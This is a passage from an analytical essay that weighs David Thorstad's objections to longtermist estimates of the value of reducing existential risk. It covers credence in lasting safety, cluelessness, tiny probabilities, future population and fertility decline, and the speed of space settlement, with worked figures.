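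Later in December 2025, Thorstad answered both of them on his blog, calling their move the "nontrivial probability gambit". He had already told Keys that probabilities assigned to models must be supported by arguments and cannot stand in for them. He now compared the gambit to Pascal's Wager, which recommends believing in a God who might reward belief infinitely. A sceptic can just as easily propose a god who punishes belief, so the dispute depends on which possibility is more likely. Thorstad said that the version of the hypothesis behind the largest estimates combines several strong claims. Risk must be 10 to 20 per cent this century, fall within a few centuries by a factor of perhaps 10,000 to 100,000, and then stay low without exception for a million or a billion years. He saw no obvious reason to give that combination a probability near 1 per cent, or even near 10^-15.

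Chappell objected in a comment on the post that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had been explaining how to reason with several models, and that his 1 per cent was only illustrative. He also denied that Thorstad's low starting probability was the default that everyone else had to argue against.

Chappell is right about the logic, and "probably false" was a weak basis for Thorstad's conclusion. But Chappell doesn't settle how large the credence in lasting safety should be, and the answer depends on that. Thorstad's list requires more than a longtermist needs, since the table above shows that a smaller or shorter fall in risk would still recover part of the value. The forum commenter David Mathers also pointed out that people want to survive and will try to make themselves safe, which is some reason to take the hypothesis more seriously than Thorstad's joke alternative, in which everyone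 in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols.

Another commenter, tobycrisford, asked whether confidence in lasting safety is itself extreme, since it implies a tiny risk in every distant century. He withdrew the objection after working out that risk need only fall in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of the century, for the expected length of the future to have no upper limit. His mathematics is correct, but the expected length grows very slowly as more centuries are counted. If risk starts at one in six and falls to one in seven, one in eight and so on, humanity can expect to survive only about 72 of the next ten million centuries. If risk stays at one in six, it can expect to survive five. If each century is worth the same, risk must fall faster than 1/N to produce astronomical numbers within Bostrom's billion years.

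Thorstad also objects that longtermists make this reply repeatedly. He said in a podcast interview that their case could survive losing several orders of magnitude to any one of his objections, but perhaps not to all of them together (quoted by a participant in the discussion of Mathers 2025, *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*). Someone who starts 15 orders of magnitude ahead and concedes nine over the Time of Perils and eight over population has lost the whole lead.

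### An illustration with 1 per cent

A 1 per cent credence in lasting safety can change the biosecurity estimate substantially. As an illustration, suppose someone has 99 per cent credence that risk will be 20 per cent per century forever, and 1 per cent that humanity will have 10,000 safe centuries if it survives this one, with the same biological risk this century in both cases. The expected future is then 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10,000, or about 105 centuries, compared with five under constant risk and 10,000 in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's model.

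The 1 per cent credence therefore makes the programme 21 times as valuable as it is under constant risk, but each life-year still costs about 95 times the original estimate. The cost is $12 to $480 on Model 1 (based on the expert survey), about $3,000 to $149,000 on Model 2 (laboratory accidents) and $1,700 to $4,800 on Model 3 (terrorism and war). Every figure for Models 2 and 3 is far above the $100 benchmark. Lowering the cost on Model 3 to $100 would require a credence of 18 to 50 per cent in 10,000 safe centuries, depending on the estimate of biological risk.

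A longer future has the same effect as a higher credence. If the safe period lasts Bostrom's ten million centuries, a 1 per cent credence gives about 100,000 expected centuries, and the programme costs a tenth of the original estimate. It then beats the benchmark on Models 1 and 3 and on most of the range for Model 2. If the credence is one in 100,000, the expected total falls to about 105 centuries. At a credence of 10^-15, the possibility of lasting safety makes no practical difference.

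These sums assume that preventing extinction this century gives humanity its full chance of reaching the safe future. Vasco Grilo disputed this in the discussion that Mathers started. He suspected that most efforts against near-term extinction would only postpone it slightly, and he knew of no model for estimating how much they raise the chance of lasting safety.

### What uncertainty about models implies

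Thorstad draws a different lesson from uncertainty about models. If longtermists overlooked three important factors, he argues, they have probably overlooked others, so they may have little idea what reducing existential risk is worth. This revives the old cluelessness objection, which says that people can't tell whether their acts will do more good than harm in the long run. Many longtermists had hoped to avoid this objection by working on existential risk, because preventing an identifiable catastrophe seems good whatever happens later.

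Chappell thinks cluelessness doesn't affect the calculation. If some models give no guidance and others favour preventing a catastrophe, we should follow the ones that give guidance. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that this works only for people with precise probabilities. If the evidence supports only a broad range of probabilities, an act's expected value may range from very bad to very good, and a slight improvement at both ends doesn't make the act clearly better than the alternative.

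Thorstad's three factors don't by themselves support cluelessness, since each makes prevention less valuable without making it harmful. Other overlooked factors could raise the estimates, and Mathers suspects that Thorstad has not looked as hard for these. To defeat Chappell's argument, a critic must show a credible way that prevention could do great harm. Thorstad has granted that the future is worth having, so the harm would have to come from interventions that backfire, as asteroid deflection might.

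### When the probabilities become tiny

Ord suggested that Thorstad might have a better objection. The published estimates could be roughly right as averages even if most of the value comes from a few extreme possibilities. In that case, he said, there is a decent argument against comparing options by their expected values at all.

A 1 per cent chance of lasting safety is not tiny, but the programme must also be what prevents extinction. If biological risk is 2 per cent this century, the $250 billion programme has a one in 5,000 chance of preventing extinction, and a one in 500,000 chance of preventing it in a world that then becomes safe. Greaves and MacAskill note that people sensibly wear cycle helmets against risks of around one in a million, so a society that paid for the programme would hardly be fanatical. On the lowest estimate in Model 2, the chance is about one in six billion, which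 is too small for the comparison with helmets to support paying for the programme.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney found the case for longtermism robust for people who maximise expected value and don't mind relying on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs. For others, the case may depend on plausible but non-obvious empirical claims. Thorstad's models rank options by expected value, so he can't object to relying on minuscule probabilities without giving up one of his concessions. He has begun to raise this objection on his blog anyway. He notes that even Bradley Monton, who would ignore only probabilities below 5 × 10^-16, might dismiss some of the longtermists' best cases once they multiply the probabilities of all the uncertain claims on which those cases depend.

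## How many future people should the estimates assume?

The biggest estimates hold only if humanity is large as well as safe. Thorstad's third objection is that longtermists calculate how many people a region could support, when they should estimate how many are likely to live there.

### Capacity times duration

Greaves and MacAskill multiply a region's carrying capacity, in lives per century, by the number of centuries people might live there. The last column of the table below gives Thorstad's expected number of lives after he adds a 20 per cent risk of extinction per century.

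| Region | Lives per century | Centuries | Total lives | Expected lives at 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^10 | 10^4 | 10^14 | 4 × 10^10 |
| Solar system | 10^19 | 10^8 | 10^27 | 4 × 10^19 |
| Milky Way | 10^25 | 10^11 | 10^36 | 4 × 10^25 |

MacAskill uses the same method in his book *What We Owe the Future*, assuming a population of ten billion on Earth for another 500 million years. He draws one stick figure for every ten billion lives, and would need five million figures, on 20,000 pages, to show all future people.

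At a risk of 20 per cent per century, humanity can expect to complete four more centuries, so each expected total is four times the capacity per century. For the Milky Way, that is still an astronomical 4 × 10^25 lives. But Thorstad generously spreads each population evenly over time, as if people filled the galaxy from the first century. Even at the speed of light, a ship would take more than 500 centuries to reach the far side, and humanity's chance of lasting that long at this risk is about one in 10^48. On a realistic timetable, nearly all the expected lives would come from the places people settled in the first few dozen centuries.

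Thorstad accepts that population tracked capacity for most of history. People wanted more children than they could feed, so economic growth soon led to population growth, as Thomas Malthus described in 1798. Since industrialisation, humanity has been able to support far more than eight billion people, but families have become smaller. Thorstad attributes this to changes such as women's empowerment, declining religiosity and new ideas about family life. Capacity therefore no longer determines population size.

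### A shrinking population

Global fertility fell from over five births per woman in 1965 to about 2.3 in 2022. A population needs slightly more than two to replace itself. In 2024, the United Nations projected that the world's population would peak at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In August 2026, the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick projected that it would peak at only nine billion, in 2056, as the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻) reported in *新研究* (2026). They think global fertility may fall below the replacement level for the first time in 2026.

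In *With a Whimper*, the economists Geruso and Spears (2023) asked what would happen if fertility stayed low. They followed the UN's central projection to 2100 and assumed that every country would move over the following few decades to 1.66 births per woman, the American rate in 2020. Fewer than 30 billion more people would then ever be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. Annual births would fall from about 140 million in 2022 to below ten million by 2445.

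The exact fertility rate makes little difference. Their percentages imply about 20 billion future births at South Korea's rate of 1.0 and about 35 billion at South America's 1.8. At these rates, MacAskill's five million stick figures would be reduced to two or three. Geruso repeats the total of fewer than 30 billion in his outline of the published chapter, *Depopulation and Longtermism* (2025), and calls depopulation "a risk, not a certainty".

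The main evidence that fertility will stay low comes from 27 countries with good records, where women's average number of children over a lifetime has fallen below 1.9 and has not since risen above two in any of them. But those records begin only with women born in 1950, whereas even Greaves and MacAskill's shortest scenario lasts a million years. Geruso and Spears find it a little silly to extend the projected population decline to the last couple. They use the projection to show how soon humanity might become small enough for a lesser disaster to wipe it out.

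Thorstad considers two reasons why fertility might recover. The first is that groups with large families could make up a growing share of the population. He answers that fertility is falling quickly in those groups too, that children often don't adopt their parents' norms, and that the process would take many centuries, during which norms could change.

The long timescale supports his case less than he suggests. A group of one million people who averaged three children per woman would reach a billion in about five centuries if nobody left. That is too late to prevent the decline Geruso and Spears project, but very early in a future of 10,000 centuries. For fertility to stay low throughout, every group that favoured large families would have to stop favouring them or lose most of its children to the wider society.

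The second reason is technology, such as automated childcare and better fertility treatment. Thorstad replies that the decline has continued despite washing machines, disposable nappies, existing fertility treatments, economic growth and working hours that have nearly halved in many countries. He adds that even a recovery would leave the population far below capacity. This is true of the space scenarios, but for Earth, Greaves and MacAskill assume only ten billion people, about the UN's projected peak. Fertility would only have to settle at replacement near that size.

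### Catastrophes that leave survivors

Parfit argued that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 per cent of people, because the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild and have descendants. In *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2023) ask whether the population would recover. If it doesn't return to capacity by itself, extinction may not be the only catastrophe that does permanent harm.

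One way to compare a catastrophe's long-term and immediate losses is to divide the percentage of all present and future lives lost by the percentage of present lives lost. For extinction, the ratio is one. For a catastrophe that kills a tenth of the population, the ratio is also one if the population stays a tenth lower forever, but near zero if the population soon recovers.

The ratio measures value for money, assuming that governments already divide their safety budget to save as many present lives as possible. The last dollar spent on preventing the smaller catastrophe then reduces its probability ten times as much as the last dollar spent on preventing extinction reduces that of extinction. If the smaller loss is permanent, this greater reduction exactly offsets the loss being a tenth of the size.

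The result depends on why people have children. If social norms set family size, survivors have as many children as they would have had anyway, and the ratio is one. If natural resources limit the population, as in a Malthusian model, survivors have more land each and can support more children. The population recovers, so the ratio is below one.

In the standard economic model of modern fertility, by Robert Barro and Gary Becker, a population loss has two opposing effects on fertility. Survivors are richer and can afford more children, but scarce labour raises wages, so time spent on children costs more. In Alexandrie and Eden's version, the population partly recovers from a loss of less than 13 per cent, but a larger loss grows over time. The ratio is highest for a loss of about 35 per cent. Because the model and its settings are uncertain, they conclude only that some smaller catastrophes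 could be better targets than extinction.

Their argument is simpler for a nuclear war that kills half the population and destroys half the capital. Each survivor has as much capital as before, so the economic reasons for having children don't change, and the population stays at half the size it would otherwise have been. In a summary of the 2025 chapter, Alexandrie adds that even the Malthusian model implies no recovery if the catastrophe destroys natural resources in the same proportion.

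Alexandrie and Eden also imagine saving a life with bed nets for $5,000 and giving the person $40,000 of capital, so that the population and the economy grow together. If that raised the population permanently, and the future held the 10^24 expected lives that Greaves and MacAskill estimate, $100 spent this way would add about 2.75 × 10^11 lives, over a thousand times Greaves and MacAskill's figure for biosecurity. Alexandrie and Eden don't want readers to take this literally, since the Barro-Becker model would have to hold indefinitely. The calculation challenges the special status of preventing extinction, but it doesn't support Thorstad's doubts about a vast future, because it assumes one.

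One critic objected in 2026 that nobody pays for protection against one size of catastrophe at a time, since preparing for pandemics makes mild outbreaks, severe ones and extinction all less likely. The critic conceded that this only makes the comparison less clear, because money spent on preventing extinction also prevents smaller disasters. The critic also questioned a remark that earlier work generally favours preventing extinction over speeding up space settlement. Bostrom's comparison, for example, assumed rather than estimated how much a given effort could achieve towards either goal.

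### Settling the stars more slowly

Thorstad argues that population growth matters even if people settle other stars and fill them quickly. He adapts a model from Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2020) that compares two ways of spending $1 million. One produces a certain benefit now. The other raises humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 2 × 10^-14, which Tarsney considers a very low estimate.

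After that millennium, people spread out from Earth in all directions at speed s, a tenth of the speed of light. Extinction has a constant probability r per year. The expected value of the long-term option is

p × ∫ (v_e + v_s × n(st)) × e^(-rt) dt,

where p is the gain in the chance of survival, v_e is the yearly value of life on Earth and v_s is the yearly value of life around each settled star. Tarsney sets these at six billion and 300 million healthy years of life. The function n(st) gives the number of stars within the distance people have reached by time t. Within the galaxy, this number grows with the volume of a sphere, and so with s^3 × t^3. Integrating t^3 × e^(-rt) over all future time gives 6/r^4, so the value from the stars is proportional to s^3/r^4.

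Tarsney's 2020 draft sets the short-term benefit at 3,000 healthy years, and the long-term option is better if the annual risk, r, is below 0.0182 per cent. Thorstad uses a later version with a benefit of 10,000 years, which lowers the break-even risk to 0.0135 per cent.

Thorstad then assumes that each colony needs a thousand years to grow before people leave for the next star, about five light years away. This slows expansion to 0.005 of the speed of light, a twentieth of Tarsney's speed. To keep s^3/r^4 the same, r must fall in proportion to s^(3/4). Since 20^(3/4) is about 9.5, the break-even risk drops from 1.34 to 0.145 per cent per century, or about 0.00145 per cent a year.

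Thorstad says that at the old break-even risk, the short-term option is now "five hundred times" more valuable. That figure looks too low, which would understate Thorstad's own case. Slowing expansion by a factor of 20 divides the value from the stars by 20^3, or 8,000, cutting it from almost 10,000 healthy years to about 1.2. Life on Earth adds about 0.9 at either speed. The long-term option is therefore worth about 2.1 healthy years, making the short-term option about 4,700 times more valuable.

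Slower expansion changes which option is better only for people who put the long-run risk between 0.145 and 1.34 per cent per century. At 20 per cent, the short-term option is better at both speeds. At 0.01 per cent, the long-term option is about 41,000 times better even with slow expansion. Uncertainty about the speed also favours the long-term option, because the value from the stars rises with the cube of the speed. A 1 per cent chance of Tarsney's speed and a 99 per cent chance of Thorstad's would raise the break-even risk to about 0.43 per cent per century, three times Thorstad's figure.

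### What a small chance of a large population is worth

In comments on Thorstad's forum post, Ord called carrying capacity a "simple defensible rough model". He accepted that it is probably a poor guide in many situations, but thought it probably better than extending current trends for millions of years. He also thought making separate estimates for Earth and for larger regions was a pretty good way to show how much depends on the choice. He said that adding cases of permanent population collapse would improve the range but hardly change the expected value.

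The demographers' own uncertainty supports him. Geruso and Spears cite a forecast by Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková that gives a 90 per cent chance of global fertility staying below replacement until 2300. Suppose, leaving extinction aside, that such low fertility leads to a total of 30 billion future lives, and that otherwise there are 10^14, Greaves and MacAskill's estimate for Earth. The expected total is then about 10^13 lives. This is over 300 times the 30 billion, but only a tenth of what it would be with no chance of collapse.

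Bentham's Bulldog applies the same reasoning to space. He doubts that people will use its resources to create as many happy minds as possible, but says that assuming a 1 per cent chance of this would lower the estimate by only two orders of magnitude. For the Milky Way, the estimate would fall from 10^36 lives to 10^34.

Thorstad anticipates this reply, saying that someone can take population growth seriously without expecting the population to approach capacity. But the numbers for space are so large that this makes little difference. Even a 1 per cent chance of filling a millionth of the galaxy's capacity would leave 10^28 expected lives. His objection matters more when combined with his doubts about lasting safety. Someone who gives safety and a vast population independent chances of 1 per cent must divide the total by 10,000. An estimate of 10^36 lives would still leave 10^32, but the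 estimate of 10^14 lives on Earth would fall to 10^10, not many more than are alive today. At probabilities this low, the case for astronomical value therefore depends on settling space.

### Raising the population and creating digital minds

Thorstad argues that, for people who accept the goal of a large future, raising the population may be orders of magnitude more important than preventing extinction. This applies if humanity is likely to have at most 20 to 30 billion more members but could have far more. He notes that it also depends on the ethics of population, since on some views adding people has little value.

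Increasing the future population also depends on finding a policy that works, and according to Geruso and Spears, governments have rarely if ever produced a large, lasting change in fertility. This goal may compete with preventing extinction, but each can also strengthen the case for the other. A larger future population makes extinction a greater loss, and Geruso and Spears worry that a much smaller humanity would be easier to wipe out.

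The other implication concerns digital minds, conscious beings that would run on computers. A region could support more of them than humans, and Thorstad thinks that if their designers made them value expansion, they would be far more likely to approach its capacity. He leaves them out of his population estimates because it is unclear whether they are possible, likely or valuable, and because their numbers might change quite differently from human numbers.

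That is a large omission, because human birth rates can't be used to estimate how many digital minds there might be. In an alternative scenario from Tarsney, computers powered by an average star support the equivalent of 10^25 happy human lives at a time, compared with 300 million people in the scenario Thorstad uses. Thorstad says that people who value such populations may want to ensure their development and safety even if doing so harms future humans, and he leaves readers to draw their own conclusions.
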